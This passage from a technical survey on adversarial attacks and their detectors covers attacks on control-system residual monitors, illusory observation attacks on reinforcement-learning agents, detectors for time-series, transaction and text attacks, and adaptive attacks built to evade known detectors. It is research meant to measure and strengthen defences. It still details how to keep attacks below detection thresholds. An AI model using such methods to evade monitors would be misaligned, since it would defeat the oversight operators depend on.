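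Cárdenas and colleagues compare this constant attack with a sudden one and a growing one. The sudden attack immediately does as much damage as it can until S reaches the threshold, then holds |r| at b to keep S there. The growing attack multiplies the residual by a fixed factor at each step to move the system slowly into a vulnerable state before the attack is strongest.

Their equation for the growing attack leaves out the detector's reset to zero. Without the reset, small early residuals would push the detector's running sum below zero and leave room for larger residuals later. For an attack that grows by a ninth at each step over 100 steps, the equation allows a final residual of 11, but such an attack would raise an alarm well before the end. With the reset included, the final residual can be at most about 3.1.

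| Attack over 100 steps (b = 1, τ = 10) | First residual | Last residual | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 11 | 1 | 110 |
| Constant | 1.1 | 1.1 | 110 |
| Growing by a ninth per step | almost 0 | 3.1 | 31 |

An attack that raises no alarm cannot push the sum of the residuals above τ + nb, which is 110 here. An attacker who wants the largest final residual can do better than steady growth by holding the residual at 1 for 99 steps and then raising it to 11.

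The physical process determines which pattern does the most harm. Cárdenas and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. Even an attacker who forced the pressure sensor to its lowest reading, without trying to hide, needed about 20 hours to make the reactor unsafe. Similar attacks on two other sensors never made it unsafe. A single large false reading has little effect on a process this slow, so an attacker would need a deviation that lasts, and only a small one can last without being detected.

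A residual that stays at exactly 1.1 for 100 steps would also look strange on a plot, since clean residuals fluctuate. This CUSUM rule misses the lack of fluctuation because it measures only the size of the residuals.

### When silence is evidence

Much research on control systems uses the chi-squared detector, which has no memory. At each step it computes

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r,

where r now holds the residuals of all the sensors and Σ is their covariance matrix, and it raises an alarm if z exceeds a fixed threshold. With a single sensor, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, and a threshold of 3.84 gives an alarm on 5% of clean steps. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares this detector with CUSUM and points to the advantage of memory against small, persistent attacks.

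*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes two ways to evade it. In one, the zero-alarm attack, the attacker cancels the real residual and substitutes one that keeps z at or below the threshold at every step. With one sensor and a 5% alarm rate, the attacker can hold the residual at 1.96 standard deviations indefinitely. A CUSUM rule tuned to a shift of that size, with T = 10,000, would raise an alarm after about five steps.

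The zero-alarm attack also removes the false alarms that the detector would normally raise. If clean residuals are independent and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance of 100 silent steps in a row without an attack is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A long silence is therefore evidence of an attack. The chi-squared detector does not use this evidence, but Hashemi and colleagues note that an operator might. The evidence builds up more slowly when false alarms are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a silence must last about 510 steps to be equally unlikely.

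A hidden attack restores the normal alarm rate by letting z exceed the threshold on a random 5% of steps and keeping it below on the rest. This also helps the attacker, because the residual can be arbitrarily large on the steps that raise an alarm. Hashemi and colleagues therefore find no bound on the states that a hidden attack can reach, and calculate its effect only for the part of the distribution below the threshold. In practice, an operator who investigated even a few alarms would notice residuals of 50 standard deviations.

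The correct alarm rate constrains only the share of steps above the threshold, not the rest of the distribution. An attacker who keeps most residuals at 1.9 standard deviations matches the alarm rate but not the clean data, in which only 13% of residuals exceed 1.5 standard deviations. Without an attack, the chance that five residuals in a row exceed 1.5 standard deviations is about 1 in 23,000. Gualandi and Papadopoulos extend the analysis to attackers who allow a CUSUM detector to raise some alarms in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*.

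An attacker who wants to hide from every detector has to match the whole distribution of the residuals, including how each residual depends on earlier ones. In *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) turn this into a constraint by limiting the KL divergence between the attacked and clean residual sequences, divided by the number of steps. They argue that an attacker who does not know which detector is in use could reasonably plan this way. Their framework also covers cruder attacks, such as blocking a signal, replaying old data or reversing a signal's sign.

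Keeping divergence under a fixed limit per step hides a short attack much better than a long one, because the divergence adds up. At 0.005 per step, the total is 0.5 after 100 steps and 50 after 10,000. But some attackers need to hide only for a while. In what Milošević and colleagues call an ambush, the attacker prepares the system unnoticed and then attacks openly, when an alarm may come too late to help.

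### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues limit the total divergence over a whole episode. Their target is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it learned from rewards which actions to take. The attacker replaces what the agent observes. Let ρ be the distribution of everything that the agent observes and does in a normal episode, and ρ′ the same under attack. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's reward as much as possible subject to

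KL(ρ, ρ′) ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, the attack is perfect and leaves no statistical trace in the agent's own record of an episode. To the agent, the attacked world is equivalent to an unattacked one whose observations reveal the true state less reliably.

A one-step example shows how this is possible and what the attacker gives up. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, only one of which is right for that state. Franzmeyer and colleagues report expected returns that are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, ½ for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the agent's expected return is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1.

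An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward to zero. But the agent then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, or about 67 times in 100 episodes instead of the expected 33. A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent then observes A with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, the same as without an attack. It chooses correctly in half of the B cases and earns ⅔ × ½ × ½ = 1/6. The attacker lets the agent keep this reward in order to leave no trace, and keeps it small by always lying in the state where the right action earns the most reward.

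For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used four standard simulations. The agent moves a cart to balance a pole in CartPole, swings a pendulum upright in Pendulum, and moves a simulated body forward in Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each simulation has a symmetric distribution of starting states. The perfect attack first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting state, then draws every later observation from a second simulation that begins at this false state and responds to the agent's actions. In CartPole, the actual pole falls because the agent is controlling the pole in the second simulation.

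The ε-illusory attacks are learned and must stay within a budget for each observation. The KL divergence is hard to estimate in these tasks, so training penalises a simpler quantity, the squared distance between each false observation and the one expected after the previous false observation. The experiments therefore test attacks that imitate the dynamics well, but their true divergence may not be below ε.

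The defender's detector, trained on normal episodes, gave every step an anomaly score. A CUSUM rule added up the scores, with its threshold set to flag 3% of clean episodes. The table compares the illusory attacks with SA-MDP, an older learned attack that has the same budget per observation but no penalty for being detectable.

| Task | SA-MDP: flagged / reward | ε-illusory: flagged / reward | Perfect: flagged / reward | No attack: flagged / reward |
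|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 | 3.2% / −189 |
| CartPole | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 | 3.2% / 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 | 3.1% / 2,595 |
| Hopper | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 | 2.8% / 958 |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as it flagged clean episodes. Under these attacks, the agent lost almost all its reward in CartPole but kept about 70% in Hopper. The detector still caught the older attack in 76% to 100% of episodes when the attack's budget was reduced to a quarter.

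The ε-illusory results are somewhat weaker evidence of stealth. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity in each task, so the low rates show that an adaptive attack can evade one known detector. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of clean episodes but no attacked ones. Over enough episodes, that difference would reveal the attack, as with the zero-alarm attack on the chi-squared detector.

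Detection was still needed because, at the larger budget, two methods of making agents more robust improved their performance under attack by only 15% and 8% on average.

### The study with ten people

A person watching the system may notice what an automatic detector misses. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten graduate students a video of each of two systems, Pendulum and CartPole, running normally. They then showed the students 42 short clips, 18 from Pendulum and 24 from CartPole, and asked whether the system in each clip was the same as the one in the video. The students did not know the study was about attacks.

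They judged 34% of the unattacked clips to be different, compared with 32% of clips under an illusory attack, 81% under SA-MDP and 83% under MNP. MNP is another older attack, which the study applied only to CartPole. The difference between the unattacked and illusory clips was not statistically significant.

The study is small, but it does show that the older attacks are conspicuous, because a gap of almost 50 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce. It is too small to show that illusory attacks are invisible, since each of the two rates needed to test that rests on at most 120 answers. Even if the answers were independent, chance could shift the difference between those rates by about 12 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise in suspicion. The answers were not independent, because each student gave many of them and everyone watched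 the same clips.

Detection was also hard because the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. The students rejected a third of the normal clips. An engineer who has watched the same machine for years might do much better.

### What a perfect attack requires

To carry out the perfect attacks in these simulations, an attacker must know the system's dynamics, including the noise, well enough to simulate them. The attacker must also see every action the agent takes and control every observation it receives, from the first step onward. Hashemi and colleagues assume comparable powers for their attacks. They defend this assumption by analogy with buildings designed for a thousand-year earthquake, arguing that a system that withstands such an attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

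Small errors in the attacker's simulation add up. If its predictions are off by a tenth of the noise at every step, always in the same direction, the divergence is 0.005 per step. A CUSUM detector that knew the true dynamics and the direction of the error would need about 600 steps to find it at T = 10,000. A sensor outside the attacker's control could reveal the attack much sooner, because the imaginary pole stays up while the real one falls. A reward signal that the attacker cannot alter could also reveal it sooner, but the simulations left this out because they assumed that the agent works out its reward from what it observes. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for protecting the observation channels in hardware, since software that receives only the false observations has nothing to compare them with.

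Attackers with less access have to do less harm if they want to avoid detection. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) attacked agents that manage electricity use and found that the false observations differed clearly from clean ones when viewed together over time. Avoiding detection greatly reduced the attacker's budget and therefore the harm. The paper adds that a defender can exploit this only with a reliable model of clean behaviour and few false alarms, because operators learn to ignore a detector that is often wrong.

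Some later tests use a modified version of the attack that Franzmeyer and colleagues defined. *CIVA* (2026) includes an "illusory" attack as a baseline against agents that plan from images, but replaces the limit on KL divergence with a penalty on the distance between each altered frame and a predicted clean frame. The penalty keeps single frames plausible but does not directly limit how the whole sequence is distributed, so a detector's success against this version would be weak evidence that it can detect the original.

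Newer detectors look for changes in the joint distribution of the residuals, which can reveal a hidden attack. The KL detector of Kreso and colleagues raised an alarm 43.5 seconds into one stealthy attack on a water-treatment testbed, while TranAD, a transformer-based detector, took 88 seconds. These delays come from a single attack and are hard to interpret without the corresponding T. At the detector's false-alarm rate of 1%, independent false alarms would occur once every 100 windows on average, far more often than in the examples above with T = 10,000. Overlapping windows tend to produce false alarms in clusters, which would be more than 100 windows apart on average, but the exact spacing can't be calculated from the 1% rate alone.

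## Experiments on the size of the perturbation

In the Gaussian example, doubling a perturbation without changing its shape doubles d′, so the best detector catches it more often. Few experiments test this prediction directly, because most use only one perturbation budget. The experiments that allow some comparison suggest that the prediction holds for detectors that examine only the input. A detector that relies on the target model's response may catch a larger perturbation less often than a smaller one.

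### The same detectors at three budgets

In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify recordings of motion, such as hand gestures, from six collections, with 51 to 1,197 time steps per recording. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM and two refinements of BIM: MIM, which adds momentum to the steps, and AutoPGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack.

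The experiments used two detectors, neither of which uses the target model. One applies the Fourier transform, which describes a series by the strength of each frequency in it. The other applies a wavelet transform, which also records when each frequency occurs. Both learn the normal range of these quantities from clean recordings and flag any recording that deviates too far from it. The table gives the detection rate, averaged over the six datasets, for attacks that could change each reading by at most 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2.

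| Detector | Budget | FGSM | BIM | MIM | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.01 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 53.5% |
| Fourier | 0.1 | 83.3% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 81.8% |
| Fourier | 0.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Wavelet | 0.01 | 44.0% | 44.9% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| Wavelet | 0.1 | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 90.3% |
| Wavelet | 0.2 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

(One passage of the paper gives the smallest budget as 0.001, but the tables give 0.01.)

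The wavelet detector behaves much as the theory predicts. It flagged about 6% of clean recordings on average, ranging from 0% to 12% across datasets. Most of its misses at a perturbation budget of 0.1 came from one dataset, NATOPS, where it caught 51% of the BIM attacks. When the budget doubled to 0.2, it caught all of them. By the Gaussian formula, doubling the perturbation would raise the detection rate from 50% to 95% at a 5% false-positive rate.

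The Fourier detector stops improving at 83.3%, or five sixths, because it flags every attacked recording in five datasets and none in the sixth, BasicMotions. It also flags every clean recording in BasicMotions. Kocal and colleagues combine the two detectors by taking whichever flags the larger share of a dataset. The combined system detects the attacks on BasicMotions but still classifies the clean version of that dataset as attacked.

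The experiments also included DeepFool, an attack without a fixed budget. It treats the model's decision boundary (the border between inputs that get different answers) as flat, moves the input just far enough to cross it, and repeats until the answer changes. The resulting perturbation is close to the smallest that works. The better of the two detectors caught at least 88% of DeepFool attacks on four datasets, but only 54% on Cricket and 16% on NATOPS. The NATOPS detection rate is barely above the false alarm rate, although the paper's text puts it near 50%. Two other attacks that try to keep the perturbation small, ElasticNet and Boundary Attack, did not escape detection on any dataset. Their perturbations may have been larger than DeepFool's or had more noticeable shapes.

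None of these attackers tried to evade the detectors. An adaptive attacker could shape the perturbation to leave the recording's frequencies nearly unchanged, so the detection rates in the table are upper bounds.

### Earlier detectors for time series

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020), the first work on this problem, used a single perturbation budget of 0.1. It tried to detect the FGSM and BIM attacks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had generated on 85 datasets. The method measures how complex and how chaotic each clean series is, then fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean values and flags whatever falls outside. An attack that moves neighbouring readings in opposite directions makes a smooth series more complex, but it would change an already jagged series much less. Accuracy reached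 97% on the best datasets, but the measures gave no usable values on 13 of the 85.

*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, EUSIPCO 2023) presents a detector that works on all 85. It turns the series into a picture called a recurrence plot, in which the brightness at position (t, u) is the difference between the readings at steps t and u. A perturbation appears as small specks. Two standard image operations each produce a copy of the picture, one with small specks suppressed and the other with them strengthened. The detector summarises each of the three pictures by two numbers and passes all six to the same kind of one-class model as before. The six numbers change differently for clean and attacked series because a clean series has few specks to suppress or strengthen.

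The new detector ranked above the old one on the original attacks, and also on MIM and PGD attacks with the same budget. The comparison is fair because both detectors were tested on the same series at the same scales. However, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report ranks across datasets, which don't show how many attacks either detector misses. They set the one-class model to treat about a tenth of its clean training data as outliers, which would mean many false alarms in a running system. They also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector, and left more subtle and adaptive attacks to future work.

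### Forecasts from shortened inputs

Time-series language models forecast from a series of almost any length, and many users reach them only through a paid interface. A defender in that position cannot inspect the model's internal state or retrain it. ILID, a detector that Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, needs neither. It works as follows:

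1. Split the input into shorter series, for example one with all the odd-numbered readings and one with all the even-numbered ones.
2. Ask the model for a forecast from each.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between each pair of forecasts and take the average.
4. Raise an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which the defender sets from clean data alone.

The method assumes that dropping half the readings barely changes the trend of a clean series. But a perturbation computed for the full input loses its effect or affects each part differently, so the forecasts do not match.

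Ma and colleagues tested ILID on three hourly energy datasets with three models: TimeGPT, which is available only through an interface, TimeLLM and TimesFM. Their main attack, DGA, is a black-box method that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Across 15 combinations of data, model and length, ILID detected between 91% and 100% of attacks, with false-positive rates between 0% and 7.2%.

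In the TimeGPT tests, Ma and colleagues set the threshold at the second-lowest similarity among 66 to 134 clean series, for an intended false-positive rate of 0.7% to 1.5%. One or two unusual series could therefore shift the threshold considerably. Even a small shift can change the detection results a lot. With TimesFM on data from electricity transformers, moving the threshold cut the share of missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised the false-positive rate from 1.9% to 5.8%.

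Another experiment compared attackers with different access, using one model, TimesFM, and one dataset, which records electricity use in northern Illinois. Every attack had the same perturbation scale, 0.2.

| Attack | Access to TimesFM | Mean forecast error | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.257 | 3.9% |
| DGA | Black-box | 0.425 | 99% |
| FGSM | White-box | 0.534 | 100% |
| BIM | White-box | 0.651 | 100% |
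| PGD | White-box | 0.665 | 99% |

With about 100 test series, the difference between 99% and 100% is one series. White-box access let the attacker do far more damage within the same budget but made the attack no harder to detect. None of these results shows how detection varies with perturbation size, because the scale was always 0.2. This scale also cannot be compared with the 0.2 in *ReLATE+*, because what the number means depends on the units of the data.

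The attacks that ILID missed give some indirect evidence. Ma and colleagues suggest that many of them failed, and of the 21 missed attacks for which they list errors, seven did not make the forecast worse. Others did, and one attack on the Illinois data tripled the forecast error.

In the test that Ma and colleagues describe as adaptive, the attacker perturbs only 40% of the readings. ILID caught 99% of these attacks and 98% of attacks on all readings in the same setting. But the attacker did not use the detector's score, so the test shows only that ILID also works against another non-adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues argue that random choices protect the detector from a real adaptive attack. Four shortened series give six pairs of forecasts, and the defender can average the similarities for any of the 63 subsets of these pairs without telling the attacker which. But an attacker who makes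 all four forecasts agree on the same wrong answer passes the check whichever subset the defender picks.

The choice of similarity measure may make this easier. Pearson correlation compares the shape of two forecasts and ignores their level, so an attack that raises one forecast by 10 units and another by 50 leaves their correlation unchanged. Ma and colleagues used Pearson correlation for most of their tests, but they also tried distance-based measures, which do respond to level. On the Illinois data with half-length inputs, the distance-based measures missed 1.0% of attacks and raised no false alarms, while Pearson correlation missed 6.8% and had a false alarm rate of 1.0%.

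### Changed transactions

The size of an attack on a list of purchases, as on text, is usually measured by the number of items changed. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) shows that this number can be of little use to a defender. The paper used bank customers' purchase histories to predict their age group (in two datasets), whether they would leave the bank, and whether borrowers would default. The attacker used a substitute model to attack a GRU, a type of recurrent network.

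Two of the attacks replace transactions anywhere in the history. Sampling Fool draws plausible replacements from a language model trained on transactions, then keeps the most damaging of many candidates. FGSM picks a transaction at random, moves its numerical representation along the gradient, and substitutes the nearest real transaction type. The other two attacks use the same methods to add transactions to the end of the history. This is often all a real attacker can do, since making new purchases doesn't change past ones.

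Fursov and colleagues trained a second GRU as a detector to separate real histories from attacked ones. They report its accuracy on equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the average number of transactions changed or added, followed by the detector's accuracy.

| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
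| Sampling Fool, replacing | 12.9 / 0.500 | 5.2 / 0.623 | 14.8 / 0.661 | 5.7 / 0.422 |
| Sampling Fool, adding | 2 / 0.998 | 2 / 0.986 | 2 / 0.967 | 6 / 0.988 |
| FGSM, replacing | 1.8 / 0.493 | 3.5 / 0.946 | 8.7 / 0.800 | 8.4 / 0.953 |
| FGSM, adding | 4 / 1.000 | 4 / 0.995 | 4 / 0.991 | 6 / 1.000 |

Detection accuracy passed 0.9 in ten of the sixteen cases, but never for sampled replacements. In the first dataset, where a history has 86 transactions on average, the detector could not distinguish histories with 13 sampled replacements from unaltered ones, but it almost always detected two added transactions. The two attacks did similar damage, changing 55% and 51% of predictions, respectively.

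One explanation is that less plausible attacks are easier to detect. Fursov and colleagues measured the perplexity of the attacked histories in the first dataset, which is low when a language model assigns a sequence high probability. Perplexity was 4.3 and 4.7 for the two replacement attacks, which the detector missed, and 6.0 and 17.8 for the two that add transactions, which it caught. FGSM's additions were especially repetitive, using only 8% of the available transaction types. But the two attacks that add transactions also always put their changes at the end, so the detector could be relying on position instead. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

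The attacks were again non-adaptive, and Fursov and colleagues do not give separate false-positive rates. The high accuracy against added transactions is encouraging for banks, because adding transactions is the realistic attack, but it does not show that the detector would catch additions chosen to evade it.

### Changed words

Text attacks vary in how many changes they make and how unusual those changes are. DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, such as "moive" for "movie". TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and BERT-Attack uses a language model to find words that fit the context.

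Early detectors looked for unusual words or for unusual changes in the model's output caused by them. Frequency detectors replace rare words with common synonyms and check whether the model's confidence drops, because attackers often substitute rare synonyms. Logit detectors remove one word at a time and measure the change in the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible answer. Residue detectors look at the parts of a text's internal representation that vary little among ordinary texts.

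Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma (2026) presented in a paper of the same name, measures how unstable the representation is. It has four steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. For each word, GPS computes how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in the word's numerical representation.
2. Hide the 20 most important words, one at a time, behind a mask. After each, compute the new representation e′ of the whole text and compare it with the original e. The word's sensitivity is 1 − cos(e, e′), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is zero if hiding the word changes nothing.
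3. Write down the importance and the sensitivity of these words in their original order, with zeros for all the other words.
4. Pass this record to a small recurrent network trained to separate clean texts from attacked ones.

In Tuck and Verma's example, an attacker changes "The film was severely awful" by replacing "awful" with "terrible". Hiding "awful" in the original gives a sensitivity of 0.014, while hiding "terrible" in the attacked version gives 0.028. The averages over all their experiments are the same two values. Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio between attacked and clean texts, 1.88 compared with 1.93, so the instability seems to affect the whole text, not only the altered words. Ranking the words still helps. Against BERT-Attack on news articles, it raised the detector's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.85 when the target model was RoBERTa, a widely used transformer.

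The full test covered film reviews, business reviews and news articles, with RoBERTa and a second transformer, DeBERTa, as target models. It included only attacks that changed the model's answer. The table shows the accuracy of GPS averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model.

| Attack | Kind of change | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 0.93 | 0.90–0.97 |
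| TextFooler | Synonyms | 0.89 | 0.86–0.92 |
| BERT-Attack | Words that fit the context | 0.83 | 0.76–0.87 |

GPS detected changes less often the more natural they were, as with the transactions. Tuck and Verma summarise their accuracy as over 85%, but five of the 18 combinations fall below that, all with BERT-Attack. In every test against BERT-Attack, one of two older detectors did at least slightly better than GPS. On business reviews, a detector that measures how sharply the loss rises around the input reached 0.91 on both models, while GPS reached 0.84 and 0.87.

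GPS also depends on which attack it was trained on. When Tuck and Verma trained it on misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every text in a set with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. Training on BERT-Attack and testing on misspellings gave a much better F1 of 0.86, so a defender should train on the subtler attack.

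It is unclear whether texts with more changed words are easier to detect. In an extended version of the paper, Tuck and Verma (2025) grouped attacked texts by the number of words changed and measured what share of those words appeared among the 20 that GPS ranked highest. The share was above 80% for one to six changes and fell as changes accumulated, partly because a list of 20 cannot hold more than half of 40 changed words. The share also does not measure detection accuracy, since a detector can flag a text correctly after finding only a few of the changed words. For misspellings, the quality of the ranking had no measurable relation to detection accuracy.

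An accuracy of 0.89 means that the miss rate and the false-positive rate average 11%, which is high for a filter that would handle mostly clean text. The extended version also tests a slower way of ranking the words in news articles. It detected 92% of TextFooler's attacks, but its accuracy of 82% implies that it also flagged about 27% of clean articles. GPS requires the target model's gradients, as well as attacked texts for training. Tuck and Verma did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

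### Traces of small and large perturbations

GPS relies on attacked inputs lying close to the model's decision boundary, where small changes have large effects. This is reasonable to expect when the attacker stops as soon as the model's answer changes, but an attacker who continues past that point leaves a different trace. The clearest analysis of both traces is for images, in section 6 of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020).

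They examined a detector by Roth and colleagues (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and observes how the logits change. Let z_y be the logit of the class that the model predicts and z_i that of another class, and call z_y − z_i the lead. The detector's score is

score = (lead without noise) − (average lead with noise),

and it raises an alarm if the score is too high for any class i. The next table uses invented numbers to show how an attack can produce a high score in two ways.

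| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack that barely crosses the boundary | 0.2 | −3 | 3.2 |
| Attack that uses its whole budget | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Attack aimed between the two | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, such as DeepFool, produce the results in the second row. The wrong answer is barely ahead of the right one, and noise often pushes the image back across the decision boundary. PGD produces the results in the third row because it keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out. The model ends up far more confident in the wrong answer than it normally is in a right one, and noise removes much of that excess confidence.

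As such an attack grows, its lead can rise from almost nothing through ordinary values to abnormally high ones. A detector of this kind could therefore catch the smallest and largest perturbations and miss those in between. A detector that examines only the input, like the wavelet detector, should not show this drop in detection at intermediate sizes. It may well miss the smallest perturbations, as happened with DeepFool on NATOPS, while a detector that tests the model's response to noise catches them.

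An attacker can also aim for ordinary confidence in the wrong class without changing the perturbation budget. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. With the same budget, Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match those of a clean image from another class. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each additional check requires looser thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate the same.

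They then averaged the attacker's objective over many random draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), so that the logits would still match after the detector added noise. The detection rate fell to zero, below the false-positive rate. Roth and colleagues had also tried EOT, but with PGD's usual goal of maximising the loss. That made the attack more resistant to noise but left the model overconfident, so the detector still caught most of the adversarial examples.

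An attacker could try the same approach on a sequence model. Against ILID, the attacker would average over ways of shortening the input, and against GPS, the attacker could keep changing words until the wrong answer was as stable as a normal one. Words allow less fine control than pixels because each substitution moves the logits by a whole step, and every extra substitution risks changing the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to match the logits of another class when the classifier has had adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples with their correct labels. They leave open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

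## Experiments on how the perturbation is arranged in time

In the example with correlated noise, two perturbations with the same largest change, the same energy and the same number of altered readings had detection rates of 2% and 98%. To measure such an effect on real data, an experimenter would have to rearrange a perturbation without changing its size and run the same detector on both versions. Existing experiments on smoothness, position and onset either change size and arrangement together or fix the size but run no detector.

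### Smoothness

A gradient attack sets the direction of each change separately, so neighbouring readings often move in opposite directions and a smooth series becomes jagged. An attacker can penalise the jaggedness directly or use a trained detector to find what makes the attack detectable. Sokerin and colleagues compared the two approaches.

The direct approach uses SGM, an earlier smoothed-gradient attack by Pialla and colleagues. SGM penalises Σₜ|δₜ − δₜ₋₁|, the sum of the absolute differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps. This sum is 19.8 for 100 changes that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, and zero for a constant shift of 0.1. A second penalty keeps the perturbation small.

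Their own attack adds the detector's score to the objective of iFGSM. Each step is

x ← x + ε·sign(∇ₓ[L(f(x), y) − α ln D(x)]),

where D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is an attacked input, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding. Another version replaces the sum with the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small if either term is small and needs no α.

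The experiments used six datasets, including household electricity use, hand movements and the spectra of coffee samples. The target models were a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model. Each detector had the same architecture as its target model and was trained on progressively weaker ordinary attacks until its accuracy fell to 90% or below.

Sokerin and colleagues define two measures:

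- efficiency = 1 − F1 of the target model on attacked inputs;
- concealability = 1 − F1 of the detector.

The table gives averages over the 24 combinations of dataset and model.

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| iFGSM with detector score, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| iFGSM with detector score, sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

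Using the detector's score made the attack much harder to detect but only modestly less effective. With the harmonic mean, efficiency fell by 0.042.

Concealability is not comparable with an AUC, because F1 depends on one threshold and on the mix of clean and attacked inputs. With equal numbers of each, a detector that flags 5% of inputs at random has a concealability of 0.91 and one that flags everything has 0.33, although both have an AUC of 0.5. Concealability can even be 1 when the AUC is 0, if the attacker pushes the score of every attacked series below that of every clean one. A defender could then catch all the attacks by flagging unusually low scores. With equal numbers and a false-positive rate of 5%, a concealability of 0.239 corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 64%, and 0.878 to roughly 7%. Sokerin and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate.

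The researchers measured concealability with the same detector that the attacker tries to evade. For each attack, they also kept the settings and the iteration with the best harmonic mean of efficiency and concealability, so the detector influenced that choice too. The figure of 0.878 therefore measures how well an adaptive white-box attacker can evade one known detector. A second detector, or the same one retrained on the concealed attacks, might still catch them. The comparison with SGM is also uneven, because SGM makes no use of the detector that measures its concealability.

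These results also do not isolate the effect of smoothness. The step size could differ between attacks, from 0.005 to 0.05 for the attacks guided by a detector, and this version of iFGSM does not clip the total change. Perturbations built from the same number of equal steps can still differ in size, because upward and downward steps can cancel. For SGM, the researchers varied the penalties on jaggedness and on size together, and the settings they tried included zero for both. SGM's concealability of 0.641 could therefore come from smoother perturbations, smaller ones or both.

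Results also varied widely around these averages. On the coffee data, the convolutional detector caught none of the ordinary attacks, so the attacker had no need to hide. The detectors were trained on attacks of about ten steps, but the test attacks usually ran for at least forty, so this detector may have failed to recognise perturbations larger than those in its training data. On the strawberry data, the ordinary attack's harmonic mean of efficiency and concealability never exceeded 0.12 on any of the four models, while the version of the attack that uses the harmonic mean reached between 0.75 and 0.97.

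The method worked poorly with SimBA, the black-box attack that changes one randomly chosen time point at a time. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that such scattered changes leave no pattern for a detector to learn, so the attacker can learn nothing from the detector. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that every detector exceeded 85% accuracy on small perturbations. SimBA also needed very many iterations against some models. The failure is little evidence of how visible SimBA's perturbations are, and a detector that looks for isolated jumps might find them easily.

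Plots of the guided attacks have fewer visible artefacts than plots of the ordinary ones, but the researchers did not ask people to tell them apart.

### Concentration, position and duration

An attacker who wants one wrong answer at one moment can leave most of a recording unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, by Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), gives an example from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bent crystals there steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, but only when the crystals are at the right angle. As a crystal rotates, two monitors record particle losses, and a convolutional network classifies the readings one window at a time. The class "channeling" means the crystal is well aligned.

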